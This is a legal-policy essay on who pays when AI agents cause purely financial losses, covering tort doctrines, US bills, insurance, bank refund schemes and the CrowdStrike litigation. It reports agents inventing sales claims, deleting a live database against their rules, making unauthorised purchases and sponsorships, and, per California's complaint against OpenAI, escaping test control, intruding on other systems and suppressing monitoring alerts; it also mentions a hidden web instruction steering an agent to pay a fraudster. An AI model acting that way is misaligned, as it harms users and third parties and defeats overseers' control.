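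Cases B and D look like the wrongs he has in mind, but Case B depends on how the agent came to invent its facts. Fraud requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true, so a salesman who sincerely misremembers a product's features has not committed fraud. Language models also make confident false statements without any apparent plan to deceive. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the sense the law needs, whether or not it is conscious. If the logs contain reasoning by the agent that a false claim would raise sales, Case B resembles fraud. If they contain only a confident error, it is closer to Case A, although the buyer loses 50,000 either way.

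The PocketOS deletion falls between the two. A human contractor who used a stray access token to erase a live database might be a vandal or merely reckless, depending on what he believed he was allowed to do. The false report in Case E raises a similar question. Ramakrishnan notes, however, that some courts have considered a general duty of care to protect reputation, which would not depend on whether the conduct resembled deliberate wrongdoing.

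### Treating the agent as an employee

Some scholars would make users and developers vicariously liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a tort if the system were a person. This would cover the fraud bot, and its victim would not need to prove that the developer was careless.

The obstacle, again, is that software can't commit a tort. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* considers giving agents legal duties of their own, so that breaching them could count as a wrong. Ramakrishnan can readily imagine an artificial agent committing something like an intentional tort, but he finds artificial negligence much harder to define. A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but if nearly all competent doctors use the model, it sets the standard it is judged by and will always meet it. A general-purpose agent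 running a house has no obvious human counterpart to compare it with.

He also argues that vicarious liability would miss some cases. An employer is not usually liable for what an employee does on his own unrelated venture. If an agent buying party supplies online defrauds someone in a conversation that has nothing to do with the party, the fraud falls outside its job. And once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf.

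Another objection is that vicarious liability could steer developers toward less effective safeguards. A developer might be able to stop misuse either by training the model to refuse suspicious requests or by checking users' identities before giving them access. Checking identities may work better, but a court assessing the model's own conduct would give the developer more credit for the training. Ramakrishnan therefore wants courts to ask whether the developer behaved reasonably. This is a good reason not to replace negligence with vicarious liability, but a weaker one against having both. Vicarious liability would be the simpler claim when an agent commits what looks like deliberate fraud in the course of its task.

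### Strict liability

Law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that anyone is liable under current law when an agent commits a crime unprompted, and he argues for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. He would add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, where a modest harm shows that the developer was also risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. The threat of ordinary damages can't fully deter a company from risking losses many times greater than everything it owns.

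Ramakrishnan replies that many of a model's benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing. Suppose a tool for finding software flaws is worth 10 million to the public, earns its developer 1 million and causes 2 million of losses through misuse. If the developer must pay for all the misuse, it loses 1 million by offering the tool and will withhold it, although the public would have gained a net 8 million. Under negligence, the developer pays only for the losses that reasonable safeguards would have prevented. He adds that liability of any kind can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

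Strict liability mostly excludes purely economic loss, so a legislature would also have to extend it to such losses, and the rule would then cover honest mistakes. In Case A, the developer or deployer of the logistics firm's agent would owe the shop 200,000 for an error that would have created no tort liability if a clerk had made it. A firm that replaced its clerks with an agent would therefore increase its liability even if the agent was more accurate.

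### Dividing responsibility by looking at the logs

Yao focuses on how to divide responsibility between the user and the companies behind the agent. He distinguishes pure tool use, where a human controls each step, from joint planning, where either the human sets a goal and the agent works out the means, or the agent gives advice and the human acts on it. In a third case, which he calls autonomous drift, the agent substitutes its own goal.

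A court would classify the particular step that did the harm by checking the agent's logs:

- whether a human had set an overall goal
- whether a chain of subgoals and tool calls connected that goal to the harmful step
- whether the step was within the agent's permissions
- whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary, such as a large payment, without asking for confirmation.

In the Davos case, the sponsorship was an unauthorised way of pursuing an authorised goal. Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor, specifies only the result, and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if it set no spending limit and required no confirmation, while a user who knowingly gave the agent broad discretion would share the blame. When an agent starts pursuing a goal of its own, Yao would release the user from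 all liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

When a client or employer isn't liable for harm done by a human, the victim can still sue the contractor or employee who caused it. An AI agent can't be sued, so Yao would make the developer liable instead. That is a substantial change to the law, and it needs more than the analogy with humans to justify it. Strict product liability also usually wouldn't cover a stranger who lost only money. Yao's standard of care is more immediately useful. It would require agents to ask before taking high-risk actions, show how uncertain their advice is, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal and keep tamper-evident logs. Missing logs would count against whoever controlled the logging. This would matter a great deal in Case B, where the logs may be the only way to tell a lie from a mistake.

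### Making agents answer for themselves

Under the proposals so far, a human or an existing company pays. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that this will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. It imagines a householder in 2030 who lets an agent speed up her internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The agents that did the work have disappeared or deny responsibility, and nobody can tell which of them decided to use the network.

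Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification connects each action to a human who may be responsible. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the system that misbehaved. They compare relying on thin identification alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murders but never the employee.

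One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it could act only by using a unique digital certificate. Whatever their goals, its AI managers would need money and computing power. Damages would reduce both, which would give the managers a reason to avoid unlawful conduct and to be careful about which other AIs they allowed to access the A-corp.

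This depends on future agents responding to financial incentives as firms do, which is plausible for systems that plan over long periods but unproven. For victims, the main advantage is that an A-corp could be the wrongdoer that Cases B and D otherwise lack. They could recover only up to the value of its assets, unless its owner was also at fault. An A-corp that botched a booking would owe the shop in Case A no more than a human-run logistics firm would.

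### The American bills

Several American proposals would make developers liable by statute. A bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley treats AI systems as products (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act concerns hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

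The other two proposals are the Future of Life Institute's templates for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (the ARCH Act) and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Standard | Who could sue | Lost money and lost data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system, or that stand in for an insolvent or unreachable developer | Product liability: defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranty, unreasonably dangerous product | US and state attorneys general, individuals, classes of individuals | Official summary refers to harm to a "business or consumer" and does not define harm | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 |
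| CLAIM Act | Developers | Clearer liability for harm that their agents cause | People harmed, including third parties | Announcement refers to "harms" in general | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents | Prosecutors and civil claimants | Aimed at intrusions; ordinary costly errors fall outside it | Introduced in the Senate, autumn 2026 |
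| ARCH Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Strict liability | Anyone who suffers catastrophic harm; the state attorney general | Neither counts by itself | Model bill |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers as manufacturers; distributors and deployers that contributed to the harm | State tests for a defective product, with extra factors | Depends on state law | Depends on state law | Model bill |

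For the five cases, the definition of harm matters more than the standard of liability. The ARCH Act has the strictest standard but would help none of the victims. It applies only to harm involving at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption to critical infrastructure or something similarly important. A financial failure large enough to threaten a state's economic stability might qualify, but a 400,000 clean-up bill would not.

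The Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill has no such threshold. It would rule out the argument that a model is not a product, and courts would have to consider whether a human could realistically have stopped the agent in time. But the bill leaves the definition of harm to each state's existing law, so the economic loss rule could still bar a claim by a victim who lost only money.

The AI LEAD Act could do more if "harm" includes financial loss. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would let individuals sue. In American statutes that word usually means human beings, so it is unclear whether the companies in Cases A, D and E could sue for themselves, despite the reference to harm to a business. The bill would also strike out contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could remove many of the low caps in AI companies' standard terms.

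Hawley and Murphy's bill is the closest match for Case D. How much it helps victims will depend on the state of mind it requires, since existing hacking law already covers intentional break-ins. Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act mainly concerns access, and would require online platforms to admit authorised shopping agents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

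The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, has the broadest wording. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would place a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. If harm included lost money, this would be close to the general duty that Ramakrishnan rejects, and even the shop in Case A might have a claim.

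### Open-weight models and small developers

Strict liability would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, correct faults and cut off users. It can also raise its prices to cover claims. If a model has 10,000 business users, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a 50,000 loss, the expected losses are 5 million a year. A company with paying customers could cover these losses by charging each one 500 more a year, but a developer that gives its model away could not.

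Ramakrishnan worries about claims where someone else has removed a model's safeguards and reposted it. Holding the original developer liable for what the altered model does could make open release unaffordable. The Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill would often impose that liability. It excuses a developer when someone else substantially alters the model, unless the developer should have known that releasing the model would make the alteration possible. The ARCH Act limits liability for open releases to reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years.

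The bills treat small developers differently. The ARCH Act covers only developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in a training run, far more than a hobbyist or ordinary start-up would use. It also exempts independent businesses that build on those developers' models. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer includes anyone who designs or substantially modifies a covered system, even for personal use. Under the Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill, a hobbyist who puts a defective frontier model into a public app could be jointly liable with the company that trained it. The victim could try to collect all the damages from the hobbyist, who would have to recover the company's share from the company.

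Ramakrishnan finds the case for making such a hobbyist pay much less plausible than the case for making the original developer pay. A negligence rule can make this distinction because it depends on what each could reasonably have done. It can also account for the benefits of open release, such as independent safety research and more competition. But a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a jury could reasonably expect more testing before an open release than before the release of a model the company can switch off.

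## The case for regulators, insurance and compensation schemes

Wider liability helps a victim only if somebody brings a claim and the defendant can pay it. Some critics of lawsuits accept that AI agents cause financial losses but would rather have public authorities, insurers or compensation funds deal with those losses.

### Losses too small or too large for a lawsuit

In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs. He had logged it into his grocery account but had never authorised it to buy anything, and OpenAI had built a safeguard that should have made it ask first. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the incident. If the agent made the same mistake once for each of a million users, they would lose about $31 million between them, but none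 of them would have lost enough to make it worth hiring a lawyer alone.

A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many victims, works well when everyone has suffered the same wrong. Agents make class actions harder because each acts on different instructions and permissions, so a court might have to ask what each user had authorised.

American users may also lose their claims because of their own mistakes. Haykel lists five jurisdictions (Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia) where a claimant who was even 1 per cent at fault recovers nothing. Another 33 states reject the claim once the claimant's share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 per cent. A developer could argue that the reporter caused his own loss by logging the agent in.

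Very large losses raise a different problem, since a developer can't pay out more than it owns. Ramakrishnan adds that the months between a disaster and the judgment may also be dangerous, because a developer that expects a ruinous judgment has a reason to rush out its next model. A success might save the company, and a second disaster would cost its owners nothing more. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. None of the five cases is nearly large enough to cause it. It would take something like one flaw that emptied accounts or wiped databases at thousands of businesses.

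### How lawsuits can discourage disclosure

Ramakrishnan's more general objection, that liability can discourage testing, applies to solvent developers too. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test how often its sales agent invents facts. If the test finds a problem, the company must fix it, delay the release or go ahead knowing about it. A deceived buyer who later sues can use the results to show that the model was capable of causing the harm and that the company knew, which may justify punitive damages. If the company never runs the test, the buyer has neither piece of evidence.

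Testing can also help the company, since it is evidence of reasonable care. But Ramakrishnan expects companies to avoid a good deal of testing for fear of creating evidence against themselves, as makers of toxic substances have. Regulators can require makers of cars and chemicals to run tests, keep records or recall products. AI developers face much weaker regulation before release, and the public depends on them to find the risks because they have so much of the expertise.

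Strict liability would not solve this, because juries would still tend to award more against a company that knew of the danger. Evidence of causation would also become more damaging to the company, because claimants would have to prove little else.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this with open-weight models. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, its logs may connect the model to an intrusion like the one in Case D. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, the victim may never discover which model the intruder used. The developer therefore has a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, it must weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless, which is not a consideration under strict liability.

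He suggests several changes that a legislature could make:

- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had failed to look for the harmful incident or to disclose it.
- It would also pay extra if it had not employed independent evaluators, and after a catastrophe its directors could be personally liable for that failure.
- After a catastrophe, the developer and its directors could face similar penalties for leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer used.

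Ramakrishnan doubts that these would be enough. He concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, and that independent parties should check that they do. California and New York have recently passed laws requiring frontier developers to adopt safety protocols against several risks, including autonomous conduct that would be a serious crime if a human committed it. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The losses in the five cases would fall far below that threshold.

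The argument that liability discourages disclosure is currently weaker for purely financial harm than for injuries, because a developer that owes strangers no duty of care faces less legal risk from its own test results. The argument would become stronger if courts adopted the wider duty that Ramakrishnan himself proposes. Public enforcement can discourage disclosure too, because a state, like a private claimant, can use a company's admissions against it, as California has already done to OpenAI.

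### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state act against someone who interferes with rights shared by a whole community. He argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against it.

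The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that the intrusion was foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its experimental models and tested them in an environment it knew was flawed. For weeks before the attack, the company allegedly missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. During this time, the complaint alleges, OpenAI was assuring the public that it tested under strict control. The complaint also describes later discoveries, including intrusions into foreign government databases of health information and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

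OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company lawyer reading this complaint might well advise publishing less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information and answering subpoenas with little more than public material, so disclosing less carries legal risk too.

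OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. The company told Boone that it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry safety standards.

Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the violations and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

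The penalty depends mainly on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting misleading statements instead could produce a far larger figure. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of deceptive communications in its marketing of pelvic-mesh implants.

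The economic loss rule doesn't prevent any of this, because California isn't claiming tort damages for a loss of its own. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the business practice itself is the violation, so Bonta doesn't have to show that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care or damaged its property.

### Whether the money would reach Hugging Face

Hugging Face almost certainly cannot recover its costs through restitution. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta is asking the court to restore money that individuals and organisations lost. But under California law, restitution only returns property or funds in which the claimant has an ownership interest, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Madrid v. Perot Sys. Corp* (2005). Hugging Face paid forensic specialists and its own engineers, so OpenAI has none of that money to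 return.

The same court confirmed in *Lee v. Luxottica Retail North America Inc* that damages are not available under this law. The plaintiff there failed to recover lost market share as restitution, which also counts against the firm in Case E.

Any profits that OpenAI might have to surrender would instead go to the Victims of Consumer Fraud Restitution Fund. CalMatters' summary of the 2023 bill that created the fund confirms that surrendered profits go there. KQED's *California Beefs Up Protections Against False Advertising, Unfair Competition* explains that the fund is for consumers whose wrongdoer has closed or gone bankrupt. People who bought subscriptions because they believed OpenAI's safety claims would fit that purpose much better than a company whose servers OpenAI's agents entered.

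The nuisance claim offers little more. California courts can make a defendant pay to remove a continuing hazard, as they did with former makers of lead paint, but this does not reimburse victims for what they have already spent. A court order might protect Hugging Face from another intrusion, but the company would have to sue on its own behalf to recover the cost of the last one. The owners of the five customer datasets that the agents accessed would also have to sue for their own losses.

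### The Federal Trade Commission's position

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency in the United States. He rejects the idea that agents are independent actors. Brinsa reports that Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He added that companies had blamed runaway systems before, but that it was later clear from the logs that the software had followed its instructions. Ferguson thinks the FTC can act under its existing powers, possibly including those it uses against firms that don't report data breaches.

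The PocketOS deletion doesn't fit Ferguson's account very well. Brinsa points out that the agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had. Ferguson's approach would still let the FTC ask which company supplied that access and what it had told its customers.

It would not automatically make developers responsible for everything. In September 2024 Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate consumer reviews. He argued that the maker of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. The same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. In Case B, Ferguson's reasoning suggests holding the deployer of the sales agent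 liable, unless the developer had reason to expect the agent to invent claims or had exaggerated its accuracy. His remarks in Austin suggest how he would enforce the law, but they don't bind a court.

Even when the FTC wins a case, the people harmed may not get any money back. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of obtaining court-ordered refunds, and its remaining options are narrower and slower.

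Public authorities also choose which cases to pursue. The Hugging Face intrusion involved hundreds of agents and drew worldwide publicity, yet most states only wrote letters. Fifteen states asked OpenAI for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A shop that lost 200,000 because of a botched booking would have trouble interesting any of them in its case.

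### What insurers can price

An insurer has a financial reason to care about even small risks. Suppose a deployer's agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a 400,000 loss for which the deployer would be liable. The insurer must charge at least 4,000 a year to cover it. If a confirmation step halves the chance, the insurer can reduce the premium by 2,000, so a deployer that can install the step for 1,000 a year has a reason to do so. The insurer can also refuse to cover deployers that don't have the step, much as cyber insurers often require two-step logins.

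Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so it pays nothing if the economic loss rule bars the claim against the deployer. Insurance puts a price on liability that the law has already created, and it can't close the gap in liability by itself.

The victim can buy its own insurance instead. A cyber policy might pay much of the 400,000 clean-up in Case D, but it would not make the developer any more careful. The victim's insurer usually can't recover the money from the developer either, because it takes over the victim's claim with all its weaknesses.

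Some insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks altogether. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. Those policies cover injury, property damage and certain wrongs such as defamation, but their usual definition of property damage already excludes electronic data, so the new wording matters most for Case E. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering professional errors and company directors. A logistics firm that had to pay for a booking error would look to its professional cover.

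Specialist policies cover some of these losses. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched cover through Lloyd's of London for companies whose AI tools make costly mistakes. It pays legal costs and damages if a tool performs worse than it did at the start, for example because its share of correct answers has dropped from 95 to 85 per cent. It would not cover an agent that had always got 5 per cent of bookings wrong, however much a single error cost. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, offers up to $50 million for losses such as leaked data and false answers, and audits agents against its own safety standard. This brings the insurer much closer to acting as a private regulator, though claims would quickly exhaust the limit if one faulty model harmed thousands of businesses.

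Insurers also have little loss history on which to base prices. Haykel proposes a federal programme for reporting AI incidents, partly to supply this data. But companies that fear lawsuits will be reluctant to report, so such a programme would probably have to make reporting compulsory or give some protection to those who report. American aviation has long used the second approach. Pilots who promptly report unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty.

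### Two schemes that refund lost money

A compensation scheme can avoid the argument over fault. Banks already run two for purely financial losses. The British one covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money. The American one, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, mainly covers transfers that somebody else makes without the customer's authority.

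| | UK push-payment scheme | US electronic-transfer rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Consumers, very small businesses and small charities | Consumers |
| Who pays | The sending and receiving banks, half each | The customer's bank |
| Customer's share | Up to £100 | Up to $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days; up to $500 after that |
| Maximum refund | £85,000 per claim when the scheme began in October 2024 | None |
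| Time limit for the bank | Five business days, or up to 35 if it needs more information | Ten business days, or up to 45 in most cases if it refunds the money provisionally |
| Main reasons for refusal | Gross negligence, unless the customer was vulnerable; ordinary disputes with a seller | The customer authorised the transfer, or gave the other person access; losses that continue because the customer did not report them within 60 days of a statement |

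Neither scheme requires proof that the bank was careless. A bank pays because it can watch for suspicious transfers and freeze accounts, and having to pay gives it a reason to do so. For the same reason, the British scheme also requires payment from the bank that gave the fraudster an account.

Both are poorly suited to payments made by the customer's own agent. The British scheme requires fraud or dishonesty, so it would not cover a payment an agent made to an honest seller for the wrong thing. The man whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship would get nothing, even if he had paid by British bank transfer. The buyer in Case B would probably fail too, because no human set out to cheat him and a bank could call his claim an ordinary dispute with a seller.

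The case is harder when a fraudster hides an instruction on a web page and gets an agent to pay him. The regulator wrote the rules with human customers in mind. A bank could argue that nobody deceived the customer, who never saw the page. The customer could answer that the agent was acting for him and that his money went to someone he never meant to pay. The customer's argument fits the purpose of the scheme better, but the outcome is uncertain. If the customer never authorised the payment, separate British rules normally require the bank to refund him by the end of the next business day. The bank might argue, however, that giving an agent the login was gross negligence.

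The American rules are less generous on this point. Under the commentary on Regulation E, a customer who gives someone access to his account is fully liable if that person exceeds his authority, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the transfers. The commentary's example is a family member or co-worker, but a bank would surely apply the rule to an agent. If Operator had paid for the eggs straight from the reporter's bank account, the reporter would probably have had no refund, because he had given it the access that people have to give an agent to make it useful.

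### A fund for losses caused by agents

Haykel suggests a pilot scheme covering unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount. Claimants would have to show only that the loss occurred and that the scheme covered it. The minimum would keep costs down, but unless it was very low, it would exclude the $31.43 egg purchase. The scheme would need its own definition of "unauthorised", because the existing American definition stops covering transactions once the customer hands over the login.

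Cases D and E would be harder to include. A bank transfer has an exact amount and a record at each end. The cost of a clean-up, however, depends on how thorough the victim decides to be, and nobody can say exactly how many customers left because of a false report. A fund could pay fixed sums for such losses, but some victims would then receive too much and others far too little.

Haykel also identifies problems with the funding. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid paying for their competitors' failures, leaving the fund to cover mostly riskier ones. If the fund covers all losses, its members have less reason to prevent them. Compulsory contributions that rise with a developer's record of claims would help with both problems, although a new developer has no record on which to base its contributions.

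Another option is to reduce developers' liability in exchange for safety measures. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers a defence in court if they passed audits by private bodies. Haykel worries that those bodies would compete for customers by being lenient. The defence covered claims for injury and property damage, which developers have most reason to fear, so the bill gave them little incentive to reduce purely financial harm. Haykel also describes a narrower version that would protect certified developers only against claims by people who have contracts for the agent, and leave them liable to strangers. This division is sensible because the strangers never had a chance to negotiate. But it preserves only the claims strangers already have, and in most of the five cases they may have none.

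The American oil-spill fund that Haykel cites as a model avoids this problem. It can pay victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then recover the money from the polluter, so the polluter still has a reason to be careful. It can do this for lost profits because the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes polluters liable for them, even to people who owned none of the damaged property. A hotel, for example, can claim the profits it lost when guests stayed away from an oily beach. Without a similar law, a fund for AI agents could still pay victims, but it would usually have no claim against the developer afterwards.

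## Whether United States law compensates the victims

American victims who want to recover their losses from a careless company rely mainly on state tort law. The states broadly agree on when someone can sue over an injury or damaged property, but they differ on when someone who has lost only money can sue.

### Two rules called the economic loss rule

American courts use the name "economic loss rule" for two rules. One leaves disputes over contracts and products that don't perform as expected to contract law. The other prevents third parties from suing over financial losses they suffer because an accident harmed another person or that person's property.

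The leading case on products is *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Companies that had chartered four supertankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines, which had broken down and damaged only themselves. The charterers wanted more than $8 million for repairs and the income they lost while the ships were out of service. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused, reasoning that a commercial buyer can bargain for a warranty against a product that doesn't work, and that if tort law covered such losses, contract law would "drown in a sea of tort". The decision applied maritime law, but most states have adopted some version of its rule. A buyer can still sue in tort if the product injures someone or damages other property.

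For AI agents, this rule mainly affects deployers. A deployer whose agent is too unreliable to use has a contract claim against the seller, subject to any liability cap, but normally has no negligence claim.

The rule for strangers is the one that defeated the lender in *Ultramares* and the charterers in *Robins*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, covered both rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm* (2020). A restatement binds no court, but judges often follow one. Under its first section, which Ramakrishnan cites to show that the old rule is still in force, nobody has a general duty to avoid causing economic loss unintentionally. Later sections make exceptions:

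- A professional, such as a lawyer or an accountant, owes a duty of care to clients even though they have a contract.
- A business that carelessly supplies false information for other people's guidance is liable to the limited group it meant to guide, for losses in the kind of transaction it had in mind.
- Someone who carelessly performs a service is liable on similar terms to the people he knows will rely on it. The New York weighers who certified the wrong weight of beans are an early example.
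- Someone who wrongfully harms or blocks a public resource is liable to people whose financial loss differs in kind from everyone else's, such as commercial fishermen after an oil spill.

An accountant whose agent gives a client the wrong tax figures could easily fall within these exceptions. A developer that licenses one model to thousands of businesses usually won't, because it doesn't know who will rely on any particular answer.

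### A restaurant, a gas leak and an airline

California law allows some plaintiffs to recover economic losses from a defendant they had no contract with, even where the Restatement would not. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant at Sonoma County's airport lost business when a contractor was late in renovating the building's heating and air conditioning. The county owned the building and had hired the contractor. The California Supreme Court let the restaurant sue the contractor, although they had no contract with each other.

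The court considered six factors: how much the contractor's job was intended to affect the restaurant, how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it was that the restaurant had been harmed, how closely the contractor's conduct was connected to the harm, how blameworthy that conduct was, and whether liability would help prevent future harm.

The same court has since limited this test. A gas leak that began in 2015 at a storage field near Los Angeles lasted almost four months and drove thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the court unanimously rejected their claims. The company's work was not intended to affect those businesses, and the court saw no principled way to decide how far from the leak a business could be and still recover its losses.

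The parties in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022) did have a contract. A homeowner alleged that his bank had carelessly handled his requests to change the terms of his loans, and that he lost his house as a result. The court held that the bank owed him no duty of care in tort because his claim arose from the mortgage contract, and that he couldn't use the six factors to establish such a duty.

New Jersey has gone further than California. In 1981 a chemical escaped from a railway tank car near Newark airport and caught fire. The authorities evacuated the area, and the airline People Express had to leave its terminal for twelve hours and lost flights and bookings. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail Corp.* (1985), the state's highest court let the airline sue. The court held that a defendant owes a duty of care to particular people, or to an identifiable class of people, if it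 knows or has reason to know that they are likely to suffer financial loss. The airline's terminal was close to the rail yard, and some of the defendants had prepared an emergency plan for such an accident. Few states have followed this decision.

Case A is closer to *J'Aire* than to the gas leak. The supplier hired the logistics firm to get goods to this particular shop, much as the county hired the contractor to work on the building that housed the restaurant. The shop would have a reasonable chance against the deployer in California and probably a better one in New Jersey, because the booking presumably included its name and address. In most other states it would probably get nothing. If it won, it would recover the profit on its lost sales, not the whole 200,000.

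A claim against the developer would be weak even in California. In *Ott v. Alfa-Laval Agri* (1995), a California appeal court refused to apply *J'Aire* to the suppliers of a milking system, because the system was not meant to affect the plaintiff dairy farmers differently from other buyers. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a general-purpose model, which is not designed for any particular shop.

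The shop could also argue that the logistics firm chose an unsuitable agent or supervised it badly. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, suggest that a deployer might be liable for either. They think negligent supervision fits better than negligent selection if the agent hands part of the job to other agents. But both are still negligence claims, so the shop would have to show that the firm owed it a duty.

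### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

The closest real test of these rules involves ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights, disrupting travel for about 1.3 million customers, and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025). According to Gizmodo, the outage cost Delta $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, but the airline saved $50 million on fuel.

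An AI agent could easily cause a loss like this one. One supplier's mistake affected thousands of businesses at once, and the computers worked again after someone reset them.

Delta and CrowdStrike's 2022 contract capped CrowdStrike's liability and excluded indirect losses. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike and Delta Fight Over Who's to Blame* reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer put the most it could owe at under $10 million. That is less than 2 per cent of what Delta wanted. To recover more, Delta needed a claim that the cap didn't cover, so its complaint included trespass, fraud, product liability and gross negligence as well as breach of contract (Delta Air Lines, 2024). CrowdStrike replied that Georgia's economic loss rule prevents a customer from turning a breach of contract into a tort claim, according to NBC Philadelphia.

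In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe largely agreed with CrowdStrike about the rule. She found Delta's general arguments against it unpersuasive and noted that two sophisticated companies could have agreed not to apply it. But she let Delta pursue three tort claims, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

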